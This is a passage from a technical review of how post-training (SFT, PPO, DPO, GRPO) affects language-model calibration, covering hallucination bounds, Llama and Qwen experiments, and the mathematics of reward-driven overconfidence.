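Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once among *n* training documents. The bound assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The third term is tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the last term is 0.007 with a million documents. If half the facts appear exactly once and the model hallucinates on 10 percent of its statements, its miscalibration must be at least about 0.39. The argument is no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or about arithmetic, which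 follows rules.

In their caption to the GPT-4 plots, Kalai and Vempala wrote that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, as their model suggests. They added that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the "generative calibration" they study. The caveat is important because generative calibration compares how often a model produces a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text, whereas the plots compare the probability the model assigns to an answer letter with how often that letter is right.

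The bound also implies only that a model with very few hallucinations of this kind must be miscalibrated. A miscalibrated model can still hallucinate as much as any other. GPT-4 may have lost calibration in exchange for fewer hallucinations, but the plots can't establish this because they don't measure hallucination, and OpenAI's evidence for better factual accuracy came from different tests.

Kalai and colleagues made the argument more general in 2025. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. A language model takes the test by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

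$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and the fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. If a model can't recognise valid statements, it will also generate invalid ones, unless the last term is large.

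That last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how much of the model's output and how much of its training text consists of statements the model would accept on the test. If those shares are 70 and 68 percent, δ is 0.02. If the model also gets 20 percent of the test wrong and the fraction is 0.005, at least 37.5 percent of its output must be wrong. For only 10 percent of the output to be wrong with the same test result, δ would have to be at least 0.295.

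A base model should have a small δ for much the same reason that pretraining tends to produce calibration in general. Multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a number *s*, and rescale so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the log loss *L* at *s* = 1:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

Unless δ is zero, some change to *s* would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end training with δ close to zero. Calibrated base models must then make errors wherever they can't tell true from false, as with the birthdays of obscure people.

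None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. In a separate argument from the one about δ, they attribute the hallucinations that survive post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

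Kalai and colleagues cite the GPT-4 plots for the claim that "empirical studies" often find base models calibrated, whereas post-trained models may depart from log loss in favour of reinforcement learning. The plots cover one model on one test, so they only weakly support a claim about base models in general. Kadavath and colleagues' results on Anthropic's base models make the claim more credible, at least for multiple-choice questions. But the plots don't measure δ. As Kalai and colleagues point out, δ measures calibration at a single threshold, so a small δ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, and it applies to whole responses. The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 could therefore accompany a large or a small δ.

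Their paper also contains a result for the format that OpenAI actually used. When each question has exactly one right option and the model can't reply "I don't know", they prove a bound with no calibration term at all:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

*C* is the number of options, and opt(𝒢) is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve on the validity test. With four options, the factor is 1.5. A model that has to pick a letter can't get below this limit by giving up calibration, because it can't decline a question. MMLU is therefore poorly suited to detecting the trade-off that the 2023 caption describes.

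### How later papers cite it

The GPT-4 report's citation count doesn't show how often researchers have used the plots, because many cite the report only to identify the model. Counting only citations in papers on calibration would still give too high a figure. For example, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) is about overconfidence caused by RLHF, but one of its citations of the report only identifies GPT-4o as the tool that extracted confidence scores from other models' replies. The calibration passage does get some attention in its own right, as in the writer Gwern's online bibliography on the subject, the *'GPT calibration' tag*, which lists it as a separate item.

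Researchers who cite the finding differ in how much weight they give it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) describes it as evidence that RLHF "can worsen" the calibration of a model's conditional probabilities, then tests whether the same thing happens in Llama-2-70B by comparing the base and chat versions.

Later papers tend to mention the finding briefly, as background. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the GPT-4 report and three other works for the claim that post-training, usually SFT followed by RLHF, significantly degrades calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites only the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

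| Work | Use of the GPT-4 report | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* | Reprint | Post-training reduces hallucination at the cost of calibration |
| Kalai and colleagues | Reprint | Base models are often calibrated |
| *Just Ask for Calibration* | Finding to replicate | RLHF can worsen the calibration of conditional probabilities |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Background, with three other works | SFT and RLHF significantly degrade calibration |
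| *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* | Background, cited alone | Instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves |
| *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* | Names a tool | None about calibration |

Six papers are too few to estimate how common each use is, but they show the claim getting broader. OpenAI's finding concerned one model on part of MMLU. Three years later, the same report is cited to support a general statement about instruction tuning and RLHF. The phrase "even when accuracy improves" also goes beyond what the plots show, because OpenAI published no accuracy figures with them.

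The grouped citation has better support because it doesn't rest on GPT-4 alone, but the works in the group measure different things. Nakkiran and colleagues, for instance, study semantic confidence, so their results don't simply replicate OpenAI's. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that the probabilities several closed models wrote out were better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, so the GPT-4 plots don't show that a chat model's confidence is unreliable in every form.

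Mowshowitz and many others named RLHF as the cause, but this may also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect, even when they trained for longer. If the same was true of GPT-4, most of its loss of calibration would have occurred before PPO began.

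## Tests on Llama models in 2023

Nobody outside OpenAI could check at which stage GPT-4 lost its calibration, because OpenAI released neither the model's weights nor any intermediate version. Meta's Llama models were the nearest substitute. Meta released the first generation, LLaMA, to researchers in February 2023 as base models only. Llama 2 followed in July with both base models and chat versions trained with SFT and RLHF.

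In 2023, three groups used Llama models to test whether OpenAI's finding held beyond GPT-4. All three found worse calibration after post-training, but they measured it differently, and their results conflict on which stage was responsible.

### Free-text answers and stated confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. The models wrote their own answers rather than choosing from options. The chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base model's.

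The comparison used ECE after temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted number to make its probabilities less or more extreme. Dividing by 2 would exactly undo the doubling of logits in the earlier examples, so temperature scaling can correct a model whose logits are all too large by the same factor. The chat version still generally had the higher ECE, which suggests that post-training had changed the logits in a less uniform way. The researchers also measured each model's accuracy on the answers it was most confident about, and the chat version generally did worse. This is weaker evidence about calibration, because that accuracy also falls when a model gets more questions wrong overall.

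The study was mostly about closed models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders couldn't get token probabilities for many of them, so the researchers estimated semantic confidence from ten sampled answers to each question.

This measure is much rougher than the letter probabilities that OpenAI plotted, because ten samples give an estimate only in steps of 10 percentage points. It also counts only the most common answer, not every option, which pushes the estimate up. If a model gives two answers a probability of 50 percent each, the one sampled more often will make up about 62 percent of ten samples on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on such questions.

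The researchers also asked the models to write down a probability with each answer. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its sampled answers. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated for the other closed models as well, and often cut the ECE by about half. Asking a model for several candidate answers before it gave its probabilities tended to help further. (The 0.078 happens to be close to the 0.074 on OpenAI's right-hand plot, but the two numbers measure different things on different questions.)

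Christiano had expected GPT-4 to be much worse calibrated when asked to state its confidence. An ECE of 0.024 is small, so he seems to have been too pessimistic about trivia. Trivia may be a favourable case, though, because a model that gets 90% of questions right can state 90% confidence every time and have an ECE close to zero. GPT-4's stated probabilities were clearly overconfident on the Manifold forecasting questions, which are much harder.

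With Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence had a much less consistent advantage. This matters because Llama was the model the researchers could compare before and after post-training. Their results on stated confidence are useful for getting better confidence estimates from a chat model, but they don't show whether post-training improved or damaged a model's ability to state its confidence. The study also covers only short factual questions, so it provides little evidence about longer answers or problems that require a lot of reasoning.

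The study attributes the difference between the two Llama models to RLHF. But Meta fine-tuned the chat version on example responses before RLHF, and the comparison, like the GPT-4 plots, doesn't include the model between those two steps.

### Chat models from 7B to 70B

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) followed OpenAI's method more closely by using the probabilities of option letters. The researchers compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a chatbot built on it, and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their seven tasks included MMLU, TruthfulQA, logic puzzles, and simple judgments such as whether a film review was positive. They ran each task with no solved examples and again with five, or as many as would fit in the prompt.

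Averaged over the tasks, every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model. As the models got larger, the accuracy gap between base and chat versions shrank and in some cases reversed, but the calibration gap remained. The loss of calibration therefore can't just be a side effect of chat models getting more answers wrong. GPT-4's flat exam average had suggested the same, but here accuracy and calibration were measured on the same set of answers.

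Contrary to the averages, the chat models had a lower ECE than the base models on a few tasks, because the base models were so underconfident without examples. Giving both models examples usually removed this advantage, since only the base models improved.

Calibration also varied greatly between subjects. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, ECE on MMLU ranged from 0.05 for high-school government and politics to 0.37 for moral scenarios. It was 0.31 for professional law, and the unweighted average over the 57 subjects was about 0.17. Some subjects have only around a hundred questions, so chance explains part of the spread, but not all of it. OpenAI's undisclosed choice of MMLU questions could therefore have affected its result considerably.

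The result was less consistent when other researchers measured confidence differently. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven base models with their chat versions, including newer models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families, without giving them solved examples. When they calculated confidence from the probability of each option's full text, ECE sometimes fell after post-training, for example with Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

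The researchers then switched to static calibration error, which considers the probabilities of all the options, not just the model's top choice. After post-training, this error rose for every model on every task when they used the probabilities of option letters. It fell by 1 to 6 percent for two of the models on two tasks when they used one way of scoring the full text. OpenAI's caption describes the combination that always showed worse calibration, using option letters and counting every option. A researcher who uses that combination is more likely to find that post-training hurts calibration than one who scores full-text answers by their top choice.

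### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

Base models were underconfident without examples because the total probability they gave to the option letters was often low, as He and colleagues found. After a question followed by "Answer:", a base model may continue with the text of an option, an explanation or something else, which leaves less probability for the letters. He and colleagues did not rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, so the model's confidence in its chosen letter was low even when it strongly favoured that letter over the others.

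They separate these two kinds of uncertainty with a formula. Let *x* be the question, *y* the response and *F* the format of the response, such as starting directly with a letter. If every response belongs to exactly one format, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The probability that a base model assigns to an answer such as B reflects its uncertainty about both the answer and the format. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of starting with a letter, and when it does, it picks B 80 percent of the time. The probability of B is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. If the model is right on 80 percent of questions like this, it will look underconfident by 56 percentage points, even though its choice between the options is perfectly calibrated. Solved examples in the prompt raise the chance of starting with a letter to nearly 1, which raises the probability of B to about 0.8.

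He and colleagues partly checked this explanation by changing the prompt. In one version, they wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, and read the letter probabilities after an opening bracket. The bracket largely fixes the answer's format, so the letter probabilities should better reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. With this prompt, the base models' confidence and ECE indeed changed much less between zero and five examples.

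The chat models were overconfident with both option formats, with or without examples. They usually began their answers with a letter even without examples, so their format uncertainty was low and examples had little effect on their calibration. Changing the examples sometimes changed their ECE a lot, but they remained overconfident overall. He and colleagues conclude that post-training had changed how the models chose between answers, and that a better prompt couldn't reverse the change.

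The GPT-4 report doesn't include the prompt, but these results give some evidence about it. An ECE of 0.007 would be hard to reach if the pretrained model had put much of its probability on replies that didn't start with an answer letter. OpenAI therefore probably gave that model solved examples or rescaled the probabilities of the four answer letters. The post-trained model may have been given the question without examples, but in the Llama experiments that difference in prompts did not explain the chat models' overconfidence.

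The prompt can change whether a post-trained model is overconfident or underconfident. When He and colleagues presented the questions as a conversation between a user and an assistant, without examples, the chat models were underconfident if the options were plain letters and overconfident if the letters were in brackets. Adding examples improved calibration with this prompt, but only to about the level of the ordinary prompt.

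#### Training on one kind of uncertainty at a time

The formula also suggested an experiment. SFT minimises the log loss of the example response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x, F) - \log p(F \mid x)$$

When the answer options are bracketed, the opening bracket roughly corresponds to the format term and the letter to the answer term. He et al. could therefore train a model on the bracket alone, the letter alone, or both.

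They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B in each of these ways on the simple task of deciding whether two questions from Quora were duplicates. In one pair, one question asked how to fix a sleep schedule and the other asked how to change one. They used square brackets or numbers in some examples so that the model wouldn't just memorise one pattern of brackets and labels. Then they tested it on MMLU, which is almost unrelated to this task.

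After training on the bracket alone, the model had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE without solved examples as the base model had with them. Training on the letter alone, or on both tokens, made the model overconfident on MMLU.

A small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on choosing the correct answer letter in an unrelated task, without a reward model or preference data, was enough to produce the kind of overconfidence that people associate with RLHF. He et al. explain that each SFT example has only one response, which is treated as certainly correct, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards certainty.

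That explanation is incomplete because pretraining text also contains only one actual next token at each point, yet training on it still tends to produce calibration. The difference is probably that a small, easy dataset doesn't teach a model how often it is wrong. A model that learns to be very confident about duplicate questions, where it is usually right, can be just as confident about professional law, where it is often wrong.

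He and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. The bracket and the letter separate the two uncertainties only approximately, since training on either token also changed the probability of the other. In free text, no single token represents the format, so nobody can yet apply the method to ordinary conversation. He and colleagues also propose correcting a finished chat model by fitting its probabilities to those of its base model.

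### Training LLaMA-7B in stages

Zhu and colleagues measured one model's calibration after each stage of training, which OpenAI's two plots don't show. They started with LLaMA-7B, trained it on instructions and then applied PPO. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a token at a random point in ordinary text, producing the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions with five solved examples.

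Zhu and colleagues used two datasets for the instruction stage. Alpaca consists of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. The OpenAssistant dataset has about 11,000 English exchanges written by volunteers. When they compared the datasets, they cut them to the same size. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

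Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most on all three tasks, and training on OpenAssistant harmed it less. After one epoch, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA-7B, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Accuracy generally stayed about the same. In almost every setting, more instruction training made calibration worse, whereas more pretraining usually improves it.

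Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because it is more repetitive. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They admit that this explanation is mostly intuition. The datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and the study didn't vary diversity separately from these differences.

Most other experiments use only exam questions, but instruction tuning also made LLaMA-7B less well calibrated at predicting ordinary text, the task it had learned in pretraining. The problem therefore can't come entirely from option letters, although the prompts at this stage did include an instruction such as "Finish this sentence:".

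For the RLHF stage, Zhu and colleagues took the model after three epochs on Alpaca and ran PPO for three more. ECE barely changed during this stage, even by the third epoch, which they called surprising.

PPO's small effect on calibration may be due to how Zhu and colleagues ran the training. They used LoRA for PPO to save computing power, and they had already found in their instruction-tuning experiments that LoRA protects calibration. With LoRA, later epochs of instruction tuning often changed ECE by only about 0.001. The fair comparison for PPO with LoRA is therefore instruction tuning with LoRA, which also did little damage. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also about 20 times lower in PPO than in instruction tuning with LoRA (0.000014 against 0.0003). Learning rates for different kinds of training aren't directly comparable, but PPO may not have changed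 the model much.

The starting point may also have hidden some of the effect. Three epochs of SFT on Alpaca had already made the model badly calibrated, and PPO might do more harm to a model that was still well calibrated. The feedback came from GPT-4 rather than humans. GPT-4 ranked responses from three language models, including itself, and the reward model was trained on those rankings. The results show that a small amount of PPO had little effect on a model that SFT had already made badly calibrated, but they don't show that PPO is harmless.

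### Does RLHF break calibration?

He and colleagues ran a smaller stage-by-stage test and got a different result. They measured MMLU confidence in AlpacaFarm, a set of models trained from LLaMA-7B with SFT and then PPO on human preferences. Confidence rose during SFT and again during PPO. They also followed Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, as it became the chatbot Zephyr through SFT and then DPO. Its confidence didn't change during SFT but rose sharply during DPO.

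| Training | Measure | After SFT | After the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, then PPO with LoRA | ECE | Worse | Little further change |
| LLaMA-7B to AlpacaFarm, with PPO | Confidence | Higher | Higher again |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr, with DPO | Confidence | Unchanged | Much higher |

The LLaMA-7B rows start from the same base model and use PPO in the second stage, yet PPO changed calibration in only one of them. Knowing the algorithm is therefore not enough to predict its effect. The strength of the training, the source of the preferences and the state of the model beforehand could all matter, and these experiments changed several of them at once. The Mistral row is also in some doubt, because He and colleagues' appendix describes a Llama 2 model instead.

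Zephyr's SFT version was the only post-trained model in their study that kept its base model's calibration, so SFT doesn't necessarily degrade it. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that SFT preserves calibration better than DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes preference-trained models that concentrate their probability on one option whether or not it is right.

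Vicuna is evidence in the other direction. Its developers made it by SFT alone, using conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared, and it was still overconfident. A model can therefore lose calibration without going through RLHF itself. Imitation of ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF, could explain Vicuna's overconfidence, but it can't explain the experiment with duplicate questions, where the training data contained no chatbot replies.

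SFT was enough to cause overconfidence in some models, and preference training caused or increased it in others. OpenAI's statement that calibration falls after post-training therefore fits the 2023 evidence much better than "RLHF breaks calibration" does.

All the tests by stage used 7B models, which is another reason for caution. Meta reports that LLaMA-7B answers about 35 percent of MMLU questions correctly. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by up to 65 percentage points, while GPT-4 can be overconfident by at most about 14. The size of an effect in LLaMA-7B is therefore weak evidence of its size in GPT-4.

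A model with low accuracy can be well calibrated if it assigns low confidence to its answers. Zhu and colleagues tested eight Pythia base models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them scored only slightly better than chance on MMLU. ECE still fell steadily with model size, because the larger models assigned lower confidence to their answers. A little training in giving definite answers is enough to spoil this kind of calibration. Training could damage calibration differently in a model that answers most questions correctly.

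The comparisons at 70B make it unlikely that the overall loss of calibration is just a weakness of small models. Plaut and colleagues later tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. But at 70B, researchers had only the base model and the finished chat model, because Meta did not release the version in between.

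## How reward training can make a model overconfident

In the Llama experiments, preference training raised confidence in some models and barely affected calibration in others, but these results don't show how a reward could disturb calibration. Researchers have offered three main explanations: a reward may sharpen the preferences a model already has, a reward model may score confident replies too highly, or right-or-wrong grading may encourage guessing. All three could occur in the same model, but they don't all apply to the letter probabilities in the GPT-4 plots.

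### The best policy under a KL penalty

The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of each new probability divided by the old one and is zero when nothing has changed. For a single prompt, let π<sub>0</sub> be the starting model's probabilities, π the trained model's, *r*(*y*) the reward for reply *y*, and β the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

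$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best π, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the first equation gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

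The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*, the starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled.

Reward training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference in their rewards. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the odds on A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 11.1, which is a probability of about 0.92. If A is right in 60 percent of such cases, the model was calibrated before training and is overconfident by about 32 percentage points afterward.

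The formula doesn't always produce overconfidence. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds by a factor to account for new evidence, and *e*<sup>2</sup> is the right factor for evidence from a grader who picks the better of two answers 88 percent of the time. If A got the higher reward because such a grader had checked it, 0.92 would be the correct probability. Calibration suffers when the reward shifts the odds more than its information justifies, or when the model becomes more confident on new questions without learning what the grader knew.

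A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one makes a model overconfident. If a group of questions all look alike to the model, and A is right on 60 percent of them and B on the rest, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so Δ*r* is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.69, and with β at 0.1 it gives 0.92. At 0.001, a value used in an experiment described below, the probability is effectively 1. The model has learned nothing new about which questions are the exceptions, so any finite β leaves it overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that maximising expected reward can leave most of the probability on a single output. This result formalises Christiano's suggestion that RLHF should push a model towards its best answer.

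### Rewards that act like a lower temperature

The effect is especially simple when the reward itself rises with the starting model's log-probability. If *r*(*y*) = α log π<sub>0</sub>(*y*), then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_0(y)\right) = \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Raising every probability to a power and rescaling is the same as multiplying all the logits by that power. The reward therefore acts exactly like lowering the temperature from 1 to β/(α + β). When α equals β, the reward doubles the logits.

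In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study this reward with α set to 1, as a simple model of how a language model could improve by grading its own replies, which they call sharpening. For long replies, sharpening differs from lowering the temperature one token at a time, because the most probable reply may not begin with the most probable token. They found that sampling 50 replies and keeping the most probable one often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. When the reply is a single letter, sharpening is the same as lowering the temperature. It can't change which letter is most probable, so it raises confidence without raising accuracy.

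Human ratings may push real reward models towards this formula, although the models don't use it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people favour familiar, predictable text, and that the reward therefore contains a term like α log π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) on top of the reply's actual quality. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt and rated equally correct, and measured how probable each reply was under a base model. The more probable replies tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

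If β were 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7, which would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.94. This example is only illustrative, because the estimate of α uses average log-probability per token and one dataset's rating scale, and neither carries over to another developer's reward model.

Zhang and colleagues were also trying to explain why chat models write such similar jokes and stories. Many replies to those requests are equally good, so raters choose the more familiar ones. An exam question has one right option, so a rater who knows the answer doesn't need to rely on familiarity, although one who doesn't know it may well favour whichever option sounds familiar. The bias is therefore likely to matter less for MMLU than for jokes.

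Sharpening fits what OpenAI published about GPT-4 fairly well. It flattens the calibration curve without changing which letter the model chooses, and GPT-4's exam average hardly moved. But a change of temperature alone is probably too simple an explanation, because temperature scaling didn't generally close the gap between Llama-2-70B and its chat version. RLHF also usually starts from the SFT model, so any overconfidence from SFT is already in π<sub>0</sub> before reward training starts.

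### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

A direct test is to train copies of one model on the same questions with different methods, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did at Amazon in *Know When You're Wrong*. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

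PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces replies that beat the prediction. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a reply more probable if its advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Xie and colleagues sampled eight replies per prompt and gave each a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If six of the eight are right, the rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right reply gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. They set the KL coefficient at 0.001, so small that the penalty would hardly keep the model from becoming certain.

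The data came from the training sets of standard benchmarks, with 5,000 samples per task, and every copy trained for 1,600 steps. On four of the seven test tasks, such as the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On the other three, the model wrote a free-text answer and was then asked whether that answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

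| Model | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT gave by far the best calibration. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but both ended with a lower ECE than the starting model, and GRPO left AUROC about the same. Alibaba had already used GRPO in the last stage of the model's training, so the experiment had no version of the model without reinforcement learning. The experiment is much stronger evidence that SFT can repair a model's calibration than that GRPO harms it.

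The results for individual bins give some support for sharpening. On CommonsenseQA, the starting model's average confidence was 97.9 percent and its accuracy was 78.2 percent. GRPO raised these to 99.0 and 80.2 percent. The model became more confident, as the theory predicts, but its confidence was so close to 100 percent that a two-point gain in accuracy was enough to lower ECE. After SFT, its average confidence was 84.2 percent and its accuracy was 83.5 percent.

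GRPO also pushed some probabilities towards zero. When the model judged its own answers to trivia questions, it gave "Yes" a probability of about 1 percent in one bin, although 44 percent of the answers in that bin were right. Sharpening would produce the same pattern on a chart like OpenAI's, with low probabilities too low and high probabilities too high.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) has the before-and-after comparison that the Qwen experiment lacks. As RLVR went on, the models became more confident on mathematical problems and their overconfidence got worse. They were already badly overconfident at the start, though, with ECEs above 0.3 on problems from two years of a US mathematics competition.

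Xie and colleagues attribute SFT's good result to its log loss. That argument applies only to tasks in the training data, and they tested on the same tasks they trained on. The benefit may not transfer to other tasks, as the experiment with duplicate questions by He and colleagues suggests.

#### Why DPO can overshoot

DPO has no explicit reward, but its loss leads to a similar result. Suppose that people prefer A to B with probability *q*. Minimising the average DPO loss for that pair gives

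$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β were 1 and the starting odds were equal, an 80 percent preference for A would give it a probability of 80 percent. Xie and colleagues set β at 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the odds grow by a factor of 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion. Training stops long before the odds get that high, but it pushes the model towards near-certainty in A even though one person in five preferred the other answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* lists this kind of "preference collapse", in which a model comes to ignore alternatives that may be right, among the proposed causes of miscalibration.

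The DPO copy of Qwen is a slightly odd test of this because, for the free-text tasks, the rejected reply in every pair was an empty string. DPO could therefore teach the model only that its answer was better than no answer.

#### A bias in GRPO itself

GRPO can also cause overconfidence for a reason unrelated to right-or-wrong rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while PPO and another algorithm, RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO fixed the problem.

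For example, if the reward is a log score and an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, the model's predictions might vary slightly around 0.8. When the event happens, the reward is log *p*, which rises by 1.25 per unit of *p* near 0.8. When it doesn't, the reward is log(1 − *p*), which falls by 5 per unit. The average upward pull is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and the average downward pull is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the predictions stay at 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group removes the difference between 1.25 and 5, because steeper rewards also vary more. The upward and downward pulls are then in the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, so the predictions drift upwards.

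OpenAI used PPO, so this bias can't explain the GPT-4 plot, and the good result for PPO is more relevant. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. Much depends on whether it rewards the model for reporting its real uncertainty.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

A reward model can also make a language model overconfident by scoring confident-sounding replies too highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports a test of this idea, in which the researchers first asked four existing models to answer CommonsenseQA questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two of the models had only been through SFT, and the other two were their counterparts after PPO or DPO. The SFT models used a range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO models mostly chose high ones.

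To look for the cause, the researchers used RewardBench, a collection of paired replies, one better ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"). They attached a random confidence score to each reply, either 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low, and added a prompt that explained the scale. They reported results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for Tülu 2 DPO 7B, a language model that can also serve as a reward model because it was trained with DPO.

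Without confidence scores, both models usually ranked the chosen reply higher. When the researchers compared two copies of the same reply that differed only in the score, the models consistently ranked the high-confidence copy higher. They did this even for rejected replies, although it would be sensible only for good ones. When the rejected reply had a high score and the chosen one a low score, the models ranked the rejected reply higher much more often.

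One weakness of the test is that a rejected reply isn't always wrong. The replies in such pairs also differ in length and tone, so high confidence in a rejected reply may sometimes be justified. Still, a reward model that tracked accuracy should at least have favoured high confidence less often for the rejected replies.

#### Two changes to the reward

The researchers tried two remedies. PPO-M gives the reward model some extra training before PPO begins. With *R* for the reward model's score and σ for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, the additional loss is

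$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

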